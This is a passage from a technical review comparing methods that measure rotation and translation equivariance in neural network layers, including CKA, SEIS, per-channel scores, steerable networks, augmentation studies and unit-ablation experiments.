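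The untrained network scored well for a different reason. Schlesinger and colleagues attribute its low error to nearly constant features. Such a feature has a small derivative, but its constant part still adds to the length in the denominator. If the varying part goes round once per full turn, an error of 0.25 corresponds to a constant part about four times as long as the varying part. CKA first subtracts each feature's mean, which removes the constant part.

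As evidence for this explanation, they point out that the untrained network's output was more than 700 times less sensitive to its input than the other networks' outputs were. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because shrinking all the features by the same factor would also reduce the gradient while leaving the ratio unchanged. The original version of the error is more exposed to this problem because it divides by the number of outputs instead of the length of the features, so shrinking the features is enough to lower it.

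The test included a third measure, LieGG, which counts any change in the output as an error when the input rotates. It also ranked the networks in the expected order, with errors from 0 for the equivariant network to 0.17 for the untrained one. But in a separate test with networks built to be equivariant, LieGG's error was at most 0.0002 for outputs that stay fixed under rotation and 0.44 for an output that rotates, while 1 − CKA was close to zero for every output. An exactly equivariant network can therefore get a LieGG error of 0 only at an output that stays fixed, and a Lie derivative error near 1 only at an output that doesn't. The main test probably applied LieGG and the Lie derivative to different outputs of the same network, which makes their results hard to compare.

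These tests also favored CKA, because engineers usually build such networks with a hidden action that preserves lengths and angles. Channels of very unequal strength, as in the earlier edge example, could have caused problems for CKA too.

### SEIS on moved maps and mixed channels

Lin and colleagues validated SEIS on the activations of a single convolutional layer for images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They transformed the layer's activation maps directly, rather than the images, so they knew exactly how the original and transformed maps were related. The geometric changes were shifts of up to 15 per cent of the map's width or height, scaling by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, rotations by any angle, and all three combined. They averaged the scores over 50 trials.

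Both scores were close to 1 when activations were unchanged and near zero for random pairs. Under every geometric change, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. The equivariance score probably fell short of 1 because shifting, scaling and rotating a map push some content off the edge and require interpolation. The high score under arbitrary rotations suggests that all the images in a trial shared one rotation.

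Unlike the tests on the two hand-made networks, this test includes a control that should fail. But because it transforms the maps directly, every channel keeps its own content. The test shows that SEIS can detect a rearrangement of positions without being given the specific rearrangement. It does not test what happens when a real layer responds to a rotated image by moving content between channels.

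Schlesinger and colleagues tested that case with a steerable network, whose constrained filters make the channels mix by a known matrix when the image rotates. They compared rotating the feature maps alone with applying the network's true hidden action, which also mixes the channels. As a baseline, SEIS gave 1.00 for identical features. For features of different images, it gave 0.14 for equivariance and 0.08 for invariance, so one cannot assume that the chance level is near zero in every setting. SEIS correctly identified the rotated maps as re-encoded, but its scores for the true hidden action led to the verdict "destroyed", even though applying the inverse matrix recovers every original value.

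Lin and colleagues designed SEIS to distinguish lost information from re-encoded information. But when the re-encoding involves channels, SEIS misclassifies the information as lost, the same error they criticise in per-channel scores.

### Damage that CKA hardly registers

Some steerable networks are equivariant only to a fixed number of equally spaced rotations. A network built for 16 rotations should respond predictably at multiples of 22.5 degrees and less predictably in between. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images through a continuous range of angles and found the expected pattern. Between the built-in angles, 1 − CKA rose to 0.04 for the 16-rotation network, compared with 0.51 for a network with no built-in rotations.

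Rotating a pixel image by anything other than a quarter turn blurs it slightly, which could produce some error. A control that computed CKA on the raw pixels, with no network, gave an error of zero at quarter turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the other built-in angles of the 16-step network, hundreds of times too small to explain the peaks. Any measurement at such angles could use the same control, which takes little compute.

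A second experiment exposed a weakness in CKA. For a steerable network, one can look up the hidden action ρ(g) and compute the true relative error directly:

error = ‖ f(gx) − ρ(g) f(x) ‖ / ‖ ρ(g) f(x) ‖

Schlesinger and colleagues rotated 256 digits by 114.6 degrees and then reduced the resolution of the feature maps by keeping only some positions. Doing this without blurring first causes aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid appears as false coarse patterns.

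| Condition | True error | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees, full resolution | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 114.6 degrees, full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| 114.6 degrees, reduced resolution | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| 114.6 degrees, blurred and then reduced | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Careless reduction raised the true error by 62 per cent, and blurring first removed most of the increase. CKA stayed near 0.999 throughout, and its tiny changes went in the wrong direction, rising when the error rose and falling when blurring reduced it. CKA was about 0.07 or less for shuffled pairs, so it does not score everything highly.

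Schlesinger and colleagues explain that interpolation changes every feature a little but barely changes the similarities between images. For example, suppose a layer's signal occupies 10 equally strong directions of activation space, and an unrelated error of relative size 0.217 is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Only 1% of the error's variance then falls in the signal's directions, and CKA squares the variance in each direction, so the small amounts in the other 990 contribute almost nothing. With many images, linear CKA comes to 0.9995, the same as the measured value, although the real layer may be structured differently.

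If the next layer depends on one of the weak directions, an error that barely affects CKA could replace most of the signal it uses. CKA can also fall when little seems to have changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* derives how CKA responds to a large class of simple transformations. A difference of 0.001 in CKA therefore has no fixed meaning, and a researcher who wants to use it to judge small errors needs a reference, such as the true error in a steerable network.

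### When the built-in symmetry breaks

Reducing resolution can also break equivariance to quarter turns, even though they need no interpolation. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) studied group convolutional networks, which apply each filter in several orientations and store the results in separate channels. A quarter turn of the image should rotate the feature maps and permute these channels.

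The trouble arises when a layer moves its filter or pooling window by more than one pixel at a time. On a 5-by-5 map, a 2-by-2 window that moves two pixels at a time covers the first four rows and columns and skips the last of each. After a quarter turn, it skips a different part of the original content, so the layer computes different numbers. For an input *i* pixels wide, a window *k* pixels wide and a step of *s* pixels, Edixhoven and colleagues prove that exact equivariance requires

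(i − k) mod s = 0

meaning that the steps have to end exactly at the edge.

A small network trained to tell an image from its rotated copy showed the effect. The network pooled its responses over all positions and orientations before its final layer, which should have made the two images indistinguishable. It learned to separate them perfectly when they were 32 by 32 pixels, but the same design could not do so when they were 33 by 33.

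Larger networks also learned to use this gap when nothing in the task explicitly rewarded it. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. During training, the equivariance error in the network's last stage eventually rose above its initial value. The final-layer error also grew in a network trained on microscope images of tissue, which should have no preferred orientation.

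A network's design therefore does not establish the right answer for a test. A low score for a supposedly equivariant network may reflect a real loss of equivariance. Since the intended hidden action is known, researchers can first compute the true error at every layer, as in the experiment on reduced resolution.

### Per-channel and joint scores on the same network

A single exactly equivariant network that scores badly shows that the score can miss equivariance. But the network's designer chooses how the symmetry acts on its hidden layers, so these tests can't show how often trained networks have layers whose equivariance the score misses. Passing a test is also weak evidence for a score when the built-in action is one that the score already assumes, as in the main validation tests of Bruintjes, Lin and their co-authors.

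No published test appears to compare the per-channel scores of Bruintjes and colleagues or Kvinge and colleagues with a joint score on a network with a known hidden action. Bruintjes and colleagues validated only their own scores. Lin and colleagues compare families of methods using a checklist of features, such as whether a method encodes units jointly, but report no measurements of the scores themselves. Schlesinger and colleagues compare CKA with SEIS, LieGG and the Lie derivative error, but do not include channel matching.

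The point-cloud test comes closest to testing a per-unit score, because the Lie derivative error sums the squared errors of individual units. Critics of per-unit scores can cite it as a real case where the average is worst for a perfectly equivariant network. The score failed because the formula assumed that each unit should stay fixed. With the correct hidden action, the same sum would be zero even though that action mixes units, so summing errors unit by unit did not cause the failure.

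A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could use steerable networks to build layers that permute channels and layers that mix them, then damage each layer by known amounts. Comparing the scores with the true error would show which ones track the damage, and scoring shuffled pairs would show how much of each score is due to chance.

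## Measurements on trained image networks

Many image networks are trained with data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the images to the training set. This usually makes a network's answers more stable under the same transformations, perhaps because the hidden layers become more equivariant, or because the last layers learn to compensate while the others change little. Kvinge et al. found almost no gain in the hidden layers, but Bruintjes et al., Lin et al. and Schlesinger et al. all found some kind of gain.

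Per-unit averages may miss equivariance that joint scores detect, which could explain the conflict. But one of the positive results also came from a per-channel score, and the studies differ just as much in the transformations and layers they tested.

### Same-channel scores on rotated digits

Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits, along with ten networks designed to be equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. They left out the digit 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. All twenty networks had six convolutional blocks and classified more than 98 per cent of test digits correctly. During training, the researchers computed their same-channel cosine score after each block.

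In every block of the ordinary networks, equivariance rose slightly at the start of training and then stopped rising, but the last hidden layer and the final output, which the researchers measured separately, became more invariant. They concluded that ordinary networks reach invariance through their final layers, not by making one layer after another equivariant.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the score. The formula has a minus sign, so higher values should mean less equivariance, as the caption of the relevant figure also states. But the main text describes the values of the networks designed to be equivariant as "significantly higher" and takes this to mean that they are more equivariant. The text probably refers to plain cosine similarity, without the minus sign, since otherwise these networks would be the less equivariant ones. The sign matters because the main evidence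 is that the values did not increase after the initial jump. With the minus sign, this would mean only that equivariance did not fall. The intended conclusion is still clear, because the paper also states directly that the score did not indicate growing equivariance during training.

The comparison was also uneven because Kvinge and colleagues could correct for content moving between channels only in the specially designed networks, where they knew the permutation from the design. An ordinary network that had learned its own permutation would score as if it had learned nothing. Scoring the specially designed networks without the correction would have shown how much its absence can change the scores. The experiment also had no ordinary networks trained only on upright digits, so it can't separate the effect of training on rotated images from that of training in general.

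Kvinge and colleagues looked for learned permutations in the weights of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. If a layer has learned rotated versions of one feature, some of its filters should be rotated copies of others. Each filter has one small grid of weights per input channel. The team picked grids at random and measured the distance from each to the closest grid in any other filter, trying all four quarter turns. Exact copies give a distance of 0, as they did in a version of AlexNet with built-in rotation. The distances stayed above 0 in three ordinary versions trained on handwritten digits: one trained without rotated images, one trained with them, and one trained with them after starting from pretrained weights. These distances hardly changed during training, apart from a slight increase in the pretrained version.

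Kvinge and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and do not claim to have ruled out learned permutations. Their search could detect only near-exact copies, and averaging over all the convolutional layers could hide copies that appear in only one or two. They also did not test for channel mixing, where a rotated feature is a weighted sum of several others, so no filter has to be a copy of another.

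### Best-match scores for rotation and translation

The best-match score of Bruintjes and colleagues can detect content that moves entirely from one channel to another. They trained a seven-layer network on six digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational symmetries. In the first version of the data, every digit was upright. In the second and third, they rotated each digit by a random multiple of 90 degrees. The network had to name only the digit in the second version, and both the digit and its rotation in the third, which made 24 classes.

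In the early and middle layers, the best-match score for quarter turns was much higher than the same-channel score, although chance matches probably account for some of the gap. The network trained only on upright digits scored about the same in these layers as the other two versions, and the three differed only in the late layers. The early layers therefore acquire whatever rotation equivariance they have without rotated training images. Bruintjes and colleagues' score allows for permutations, but their results on augmentation with rotated images largely agree with those of Kvinge and colleagues.

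Their positive result concerns translation. They trained ResNet-44 networks on CIFAR-10, each with one of four kinds of augmentation, and measured the networks' responses to diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops, which in effect shift the image within the frame, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image changes, both raised the scores in the middle, late and final parts of the network. Horizontal flips made no clear difference. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered the score in the middle layers.

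For translation, the same-channel and best-match scores did not differ under any kind of augmentation. This is expected, because convolution shifts each channel's map along with the image and keeps it in the same channel. The main part of translation's action on the hidden layer is therefore known in advance, and it matches the assumption behind the same-channel score.

### A joint score under small transformations

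Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without random geometric changes to the images. They then computed SEIS, their joint score over positions, using changes of the same kind: rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent of the image size, and scaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.1.

In the deeper layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. In the deepest layer, invariance was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. ResNets with 50 and 101 layers showed the same pattern. In networks trained for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, augmentation also raised equivariance from about 0.44 to 0.63 in an early layer of the decoder. The decoder is the part of the network that rebuilds a full-sized map from the condensed image.

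Lin and colleagues describe the classification result as consistent with the Pearson-correlation measurements of Bruintjes and colleagues, even though those measurements are averages of per-channel scores, the kind that Lin and colleagues criticise.

The gain in invariance may be partly due to chance. In a separate experiment on what appears to be the same unaugmented network, Lin and colleagues report an invariance of about 0.34 in the deepest layer, not 0.28. That difference of 0.06 is nearly half the reported gain of 0.13.

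The changes to the images are small, so a deep layer could also score well mainly by being insensitive to them. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for 32-pixel images, the last feature maps are only 4 by 4, and each position covers 8 pixels of the image's width. A 5 per cent shift is then a fifth of a position, and a 15-degree rotation moves even the corner positions by only about half a position. Insensitivity would be an even more likely explanation if each image in a batch received its own random change, because a single fitted map would have to suit all of them and the best compromise would be close to the identity. Greater insensitivity would raise the equivariance and invariance scores together, which is the pattern Lin and colleagues observed.

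### Whole-layer similarity across tasks

Schlesinger and colleagues used CKA, which allows channels to mix. They compared networks trained with and without rotated examples. The tasks were image recognition, colourisation of photographs, and two physics problems (predicting fluid flow and stress in a material). The physics data came both as grids and as point clouds. For images and grids, they tested convolutional networks, a U-Net (a convolutional network that produces an image-sized output), vision transformers and a perceptron. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and measured the response to quarter turns for images and grids, and to 16 angles for point clouds.

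Augmentation raised CKA in the final layer on most tasks. The exception was colourisation, which Schlesinger and colleagues suggest depends more on texture than on position. A network that colours each spot according to the local texture may respond similarly to upright and rotated images even without augmentation, which would leave little room for improvement.

In image recognition, a gain in the final layer could be entirely due to invariance, because a rotated image keeps its label and CKA gives an invariant layer a perfect score. The physics tasks are better evidence of equivariance. When the input rotates, the correct flow rotates too, so the horizontal part of the velocity becomes vertical and vice versa. A network that predicts the flow accurately can't be invariant, and comparing each output channel only with itself would give a low score even if every prediction were perfect.

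Schlesinger and colleagues also tracked CKA in every layer during training, but the improvement they report is in the final layer. Kvinge and colleagues also found that invariance increased in the final layer.

### How far the results conflict

| Study | Transformation tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | Rotation by multiples of 45° | Before, during and after training on rotated digits | Almost no gain in hidden layers |
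| Bruintjes and colleagues | Quarter turns | Upright or rotated training digits | No difference until the late layers |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | Shifts of 1 to 16 pixels | With or without random crops | Gain from the middle layers onward |
| Lin and colleagues | Small rotations, shifts and scaling | With or without similar changes in training | Gain in deeper layers |
| Schlesinger and colleagues | Quarter turns, or 16 angles for point clouds | With or without rotated examples | Gain in the final layer on most tasks |

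The two negative results concern large rotations in early and middle layers, and both come from small networks trained on digits. The positive results concern shifts, small changes, or layers near the output. The results conflict less than they first appear to, because no two studies had opposite results for the same transformation at the same depth in similar networks.

The type of score could still explain part of the difference, because per-channel scores are most likely to fail on large rotations. For the two brightness channels described earlier, the correlation between a channel's new map and its rotated old map is the cosine of the rotation angle. This correlation averages 0.99 over random rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, as in the tests by Lin and colleagues, and 0 over the eight rotations that Kvinge and colleagues used. Ignoring channel mixing barely changes the score in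 the first case but can hide perfect equivariance in the second.

For upright and rotated digits, Bruintjes and colleagues allowed for a learned permutation and still found no effect in the early and middle layers, which makes a permutation a less likely explanation. Learned mixing of channels remains possible. One could test for it by fitting a linear map between channels at each hidden layer, checking the map on new images, and comparing networks trained with and without rotated digits. No published study appears to have scored the same augmented networks with both a single-neuron score and a linear map.

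### Vision transformers

Convolution makes a network roughly equivariant to shifts by design. A vision transformer lacks this built-in equivariance. It cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then combines information from all the patches.

Bruintjes and colleagues compared two patch-based networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, with four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The patch-based networks had lower scores for both translation and rotation in the early and middle layers. Some of the difference for translation may come from the patches. If patches are 16 pixels wide, a common choice, only two of the 32 diagonal shifts in the test move the content by whole patches. The other 30 shifts change how the content is divided into patches.

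The networks' ranking for rotation changed near the output. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the highest scores in the hidden layers but the lowest in the final layer, while the vision transformer had the highest score of all six networks after pooling. A network's hidden-layer average was therefore a poor guide to the stability of its final representation. Bruintjes and colleagues also found that networks with higher translation scores tended to be more accurate, most clearly in the final layer, but that rotation scores before pooling had little relation to accuracy. With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

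Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with SEIS, again using small changes to the image:

| Network | Equivariance, first to last layer | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94 to 0.51 | 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.44 to 0.47, peaking at 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 (MLP-Mixer) | 0.36 to about 0.60 | 0.03 rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

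Both studies found that convolutional networks are more equivariant than transformers in early layers, although one scored each channel separately and the other used a joint score over positions. The size of this early gap is uncertain because early convolutional layers have far more positions than a transformer has patches, and having more positions raises SEIS by chance. By the last layer, the ResNet and the transformer had similar scores.

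Lin and colleagues also removed the transformer's position codes, shuffled them or replaced them with noise. Average equivariance fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47, and they concluded that position codes make the network respond more consistently. But they didn't retrain the network after changing the codes, so the drop may just reflect unfamiliar input. The conclusion also can't hold for every transformation. Without position codes, a standard vision transformer treats its patches as an unordered set, so rearranging whole patches rearranges its patch outputs in the same way. Removing the codes would therefore make the network perfectly equivariant to shifts by whole patches that wrap around at the edges.

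### Rotated copies of features

An average score doesn't show where a feature's content goes when the image rotates. To trace this, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual channels and their weights in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They found many families of channels that detect the same feature in different orientations, including edges, lines and the boundaries between fine and coarse texture. In one family of ten curve detectors, rotating a curve that activates one detector makes the others respond in turn, so the hidden action is approximately a channel permutation.

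Rotated families are common in the early layers but less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. Olah and colleagues also traced how later channels combine these families. In one case, channels that detect a colour contrast in different directions feed into a channel that responds to one colour surrounded by another, in any orientation. The combined response is roughly invariant to rotation although its inputs are not, so a layer can have low same-channel scores even when sums of its channels are invariant.

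To check that the neuron families they had identified in InceptionV1 were real, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts to many of those families, such as curve and fur detectors.

These copies support scoring methods that match channels with one another, and they are evidence that a transformation need not scatter a feature beyond recognition. But the copies are inexact, and some families have members missing. The curve detectors also show why matching single channels may not be enough. If their ten orientations are evenly spaced, they are 36 degrees apart, so a quarter turn moves each detector's feature two and a half steps, halfway between two other detectors. The best single match is then 18 degrees off, and a weighted sum of the two neighbours might fit better. A search for copies at multiples of a quarter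 turn, like the one Kvinge and colleagues ran in AlexNet, would find only the detector facing the opposite way.

Olah and colleagues selected and inspected neuron families by hand, so their work does not show how much of a layer's activity these families explain. They also note that a network can be equivariant in many ways without having transformed copies of neurons.

### Fitted maps in AlexNet

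Lenc and Vedaldi provide the clearest case of a trained network in which few channels keep their own content but the layer as a whole is close to equivariant. Their experiments on AlexNet are more than a decade old, but they measured both properties in the same layers. Rotating ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees raised the network's error from 43 to 75 per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi then corrected for the rotation at one layer at a time, using the classification-trained maps described earlier, which rearrange positions and then mix channels.

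They also used the fitted maps to estimate how many channels do not need the mixing. They replaced the mixing weights with the channel's own turned map for as many channels as possible without making the classification result more than 5 per cent worse in relative terms. Those channels count as approximately invariant in the same sense as in the score of Kvinge and colleagues.

| Layer | Error after correcting a 90° turn | Invariant channels, 90° turn | Invariant channels, horizontal flip |
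|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 11% | 51% |
| Conv3 | 47% | 31% | 62% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 26% | 89% |
| Conv5 | 53% | 22% | 99.6% |

In the second layer, only 27 of 256 channels held the same content after the rotation, but the linear map removed about nine-tenths of the additional error the rotation caused. Averaging same-channel comparisons would give this layer a low equivariance score, even though a linear correction recovers almost everything the rest of the network needs.

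The added map is unlikely to be simply improving the classifier, because it made little difference for horizontal flips. Flipped photographs caused almost no additional error to begin with, and adding a map left the error about the same, between 43 and 45 per cent.

The fitted maps also suggest that channels mix. For vertical flips, the best sparse map used 25 old values to predict each new one, whereas five were enough for the hand-designed features described earlier. If each channel's content simply moved to another channel, one value would be enough. The comparison isn't conclusive, because using more values can also compensate for imperfect sampling of positions. Lenc and Vedaldi applied the maps before the ReLU, where any invertible mixing is possible in theory, and found the maps harder to learn after the ReLU.

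By AlexNet's fifth layer, nearly all channels were invariant to horizontal flips, which are common in the training data because photographs often show the same kinds of object facing left and right. The share was far lower for 90-degree turns and vertical flips, which were absent from training. This suggests that when a transformation is common in the training data, individual channels in deep layers can become invariant to it, and a per-channel score will detect this. However, the comparison is between different transformations in one network, so the difference could come from the images themselves rather than from how often flipped versions appeared in training.

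### Position encoded across channels

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that information about position can survive global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its average. One network could identify a location on a grid from the pooled channel values alone. In a second network, shuffling the order of the channels after pooling interfered with reading out the position but had much less effect on recognising the object.

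If shifting an image only moved each channel's map, without pushing anything off the edge, the maps' averages would stay the same and contain no information about position. Position can still be recovered from the averages, so the channels depart systematically from ideal shift equivariance. This departure lowers a same-channel score only slightly, even though later layers can use it to determine where an object is.

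Bruintjes and colleagues cite this work as their reason for trying a best-match score on translation. They found no gap between the two scores and concluded that any learned translation equivariance is just invariance. But the two results are compatible, because if position slightly changes the relative strengths of many channels, the best match for each map will usually still be the same channel, and both scores will be equal.

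The shuffling experiment shows that it matters which channel has which value, but it does not rule out that a few channels each indicate the position quite well on their own. Testing this would require predicting the position from each channel alone and comparing the accuracy with that of all the channels together.

### Robust answers from units that change

Some networks give stable answers even though their units are not invariant. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise faces and objects, showing them transformed images from only some of the categories. They used 12 transformations, including blur, noise and rotation, and then tested the networks on transformed images from all the categories.

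For each unit and image, they computed

h = 1 − |f(gx) − f(x)| / ( f(gx) + f(x) )

so a unit that drops from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 0.5. They averaged this only over images for which the unit was active. To define "active", they chose the highest threshold at which silencing all the inactive units cost about 1 per cent of accuracy. They also found that the older rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, which considers only a unit's top one per cent of responses, leaves out activity that the network needs.

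When only a few categories had been transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images from those categories very well despite low unit invariance. This is weaker evidence for a distributed code than it seems, because if only a few people's faces appear blurred in training, a network can infer from the blur that a face belongs to one of them. The networks evidently used this cue, since they often misclassified blurred images from other categories as belonging to the categories that had been blurred in training.

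Rotation is a better test than blur. The networks learned to recognise rotated faces when every category had appeared rotated in training, but unit invariance increased much less than it did for blur. Jang and colleagues found some units that responded mainly to upright images, others mainly to rotated ones, and many in between. A readout that weights both groups can give a stable answer even when the responses of individual units change a lot. This does not show that the layer is equivariant, because Jang and colleagues did not test whether one fixed rule connects the upright and rotated responses.

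The same experiments also support per-unit scores. Training with any of the transformations raised unit invariance, and the increase grew with the number of transformed categories. Across all the transformations, networks with more invariant units were better at recognising transformed images from categories that had appeared in training only in their original form. The average single-unit score was a good predictor of whether accuracy on familiar combinations of category and transformation would carry over to new ones, although it was a poor predictor of the accuracy on familiar combinations itself.

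## Experiments on whether single units are meaningful directions

The criticism of per-unit scores depends on the premise that networks store information in patterns across units. The strongest form of this premise is that the units are an arbitrary set of axes, and any other set would describe a layer's activations equally well. Researchers can test this by replacing the units with random mixtures of units and checking what is lost.

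### Random mixtures in place of units

The test rotates activation space, not the image, by multiplying a layer's activations f(x) by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The network can still compute the same function, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, and linear CKA and canonical correlations don't change. Only measurements on single units can get worse. If they don't, the original units were no more meaningful than random directions.

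Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran an early version of this test in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most strongly, then did the same for random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round lower stroke, while one random direction's top images shared a lower left loop. The results for photographs in AlexNet looked similar. They concluded that meaning belongs to "the space, rather than the individual units". But they judged the images by eye, without a score, and their figures for digits show only four units and four random directions.

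In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and scored a layer as follows:

1. For each channel, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
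3. Compare this region with the region labelled with each concept, by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers.
4. If the best of these ratios is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that concept.
5. Count the different concepts that the layer's channels detect.

A random rotation of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places reduced this count by 80 per cent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. The score counts distinct concepts, so some of the drop could come from several rotated units detecting the same concept. But the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that the best original unit matched most concepts better than the best rotated unit. It also reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in a second network.

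The two studies differ mainly because a direction's strongest images are a poor guide to the rest of its activity. Suppose a rotated unit responds to five concepts. Its ten strongest images may all show the one concept that produces the largest responses, so the unit looks coherent. The labelled-pixel score is a stricter test. If a concept covers 0.5 per cent of all positions and an original unit's marked region overlaps it on 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. If the rotated unit's overlap is split equally among five such concepts, each ratio falls to 0.02, which is below the cut-off.

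The choice of layer may also matter. Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about high-level units and did not name the AlexNet layer they tested. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden units in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, tend to respond to a variety of concepts. The best image for one of these units was a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub. A rotation could destroy less interpretability in such a layer because its units are less interpretable to begin with.

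The rotation experiments show that single units match human concepts better than random directions do, which rules out the strongest form of the premise. They don't show that single units match concepts better than the best weighted sum of units. Bau and colleagues expected networks to learn partly non-local codes and noted that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. A layer can therefore have privileged axes and still encode some information across several units.

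### The same test for stability scores

Bau and colleagues measured how well units match concepts, not how stable the units are when an image is transformed. Nobody seems to have published results from the rotation test using a stability score, although it would take little extra computation.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance across images, and the transformation causes uncorrelated changes in them. Twenty units don't respond to the transformation, so their normalized variance (NV) is 0, and the other 80 have an NV of 1. After a random rotation of the activation space, each new unit's NV is a weighted average of the old ones, and nearly all of the new values lie between 0.65 and 0.95. The layer's average is about 0.8 before and after.

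Testing whether single units are special therefore requires the spread of scores, not the average. If the original units range from very stable to very unstable while rotated ones all score about the same, then training has concentrated the stability in particular units. If the two spreads look alike, a unit's score describes it no better than the layer's average does.

### Does a unit's score predict its importance?

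A unit can have a clear meaning and still matter little to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then ablated (set to zero) one unit or channel at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

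A unit's selectivity did not reliably predict how much damage removing it would do. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

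They also found that networks that generalize well depend less on any one unit. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed growing numbers of channels from each. The five networks that generalized best withstood this better than the five that generalized worst. A distributed code could explain this result, but a network that stores copies of each feature in several units would also survive the loss of one, even though every copy could be read on its own.

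Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower accuracy by only 0.1 points.

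More than half the channels in the fifth convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Removing the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing ten random channels had a negligible effect.

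*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating units in a trained network shows whether the network uses them, but not whether it needed to learn selective units. The paper also describes a follow-up in which removing units cumulatively made selectivity look beneficial, perhaps because redundancy masks the loss of a single unit.

Like selectivity scores, stability scores such as NV describe how a unit responds, not how much later layers rely on it. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports Ukita's (2018) finding that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed image classifiers more than removing units with a weak preference. A unit that prefers one orientation scores poorly on rotation invariance because its response changes when the image rotates. The units that lower a layer's average score in those networks are therefore among the ones the networks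 rely on most.

One could test this directly by removing units in order of their stability and measuring accuracy on transformed images. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest reporting accuracy separately for each class and angle. A unit might matter only for images turned by about 90 degrees, and an average over all angles would hide this effect.

### More features than units

Rotation and ablation experiments treat individual units as the natural candidates for meaningful directions, but a layer may have too few units for each feature to get its own. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition as a network encoding more features than it has perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One of these networks held 400 features in 30 neurons, according to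 Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose two units have to represent three features, a horizontal line and lines at 60 and 120 degrees:

| Line in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1 | 0 |
| 60 degrees | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 120 degrees | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart in activation space. The next layer can compute one weighted sum for each line, using that line's pattern as the weights. For a horizontal line, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the line perfectly. If the image contains both a horizontal line and a 60-degree line, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both lines register at only half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

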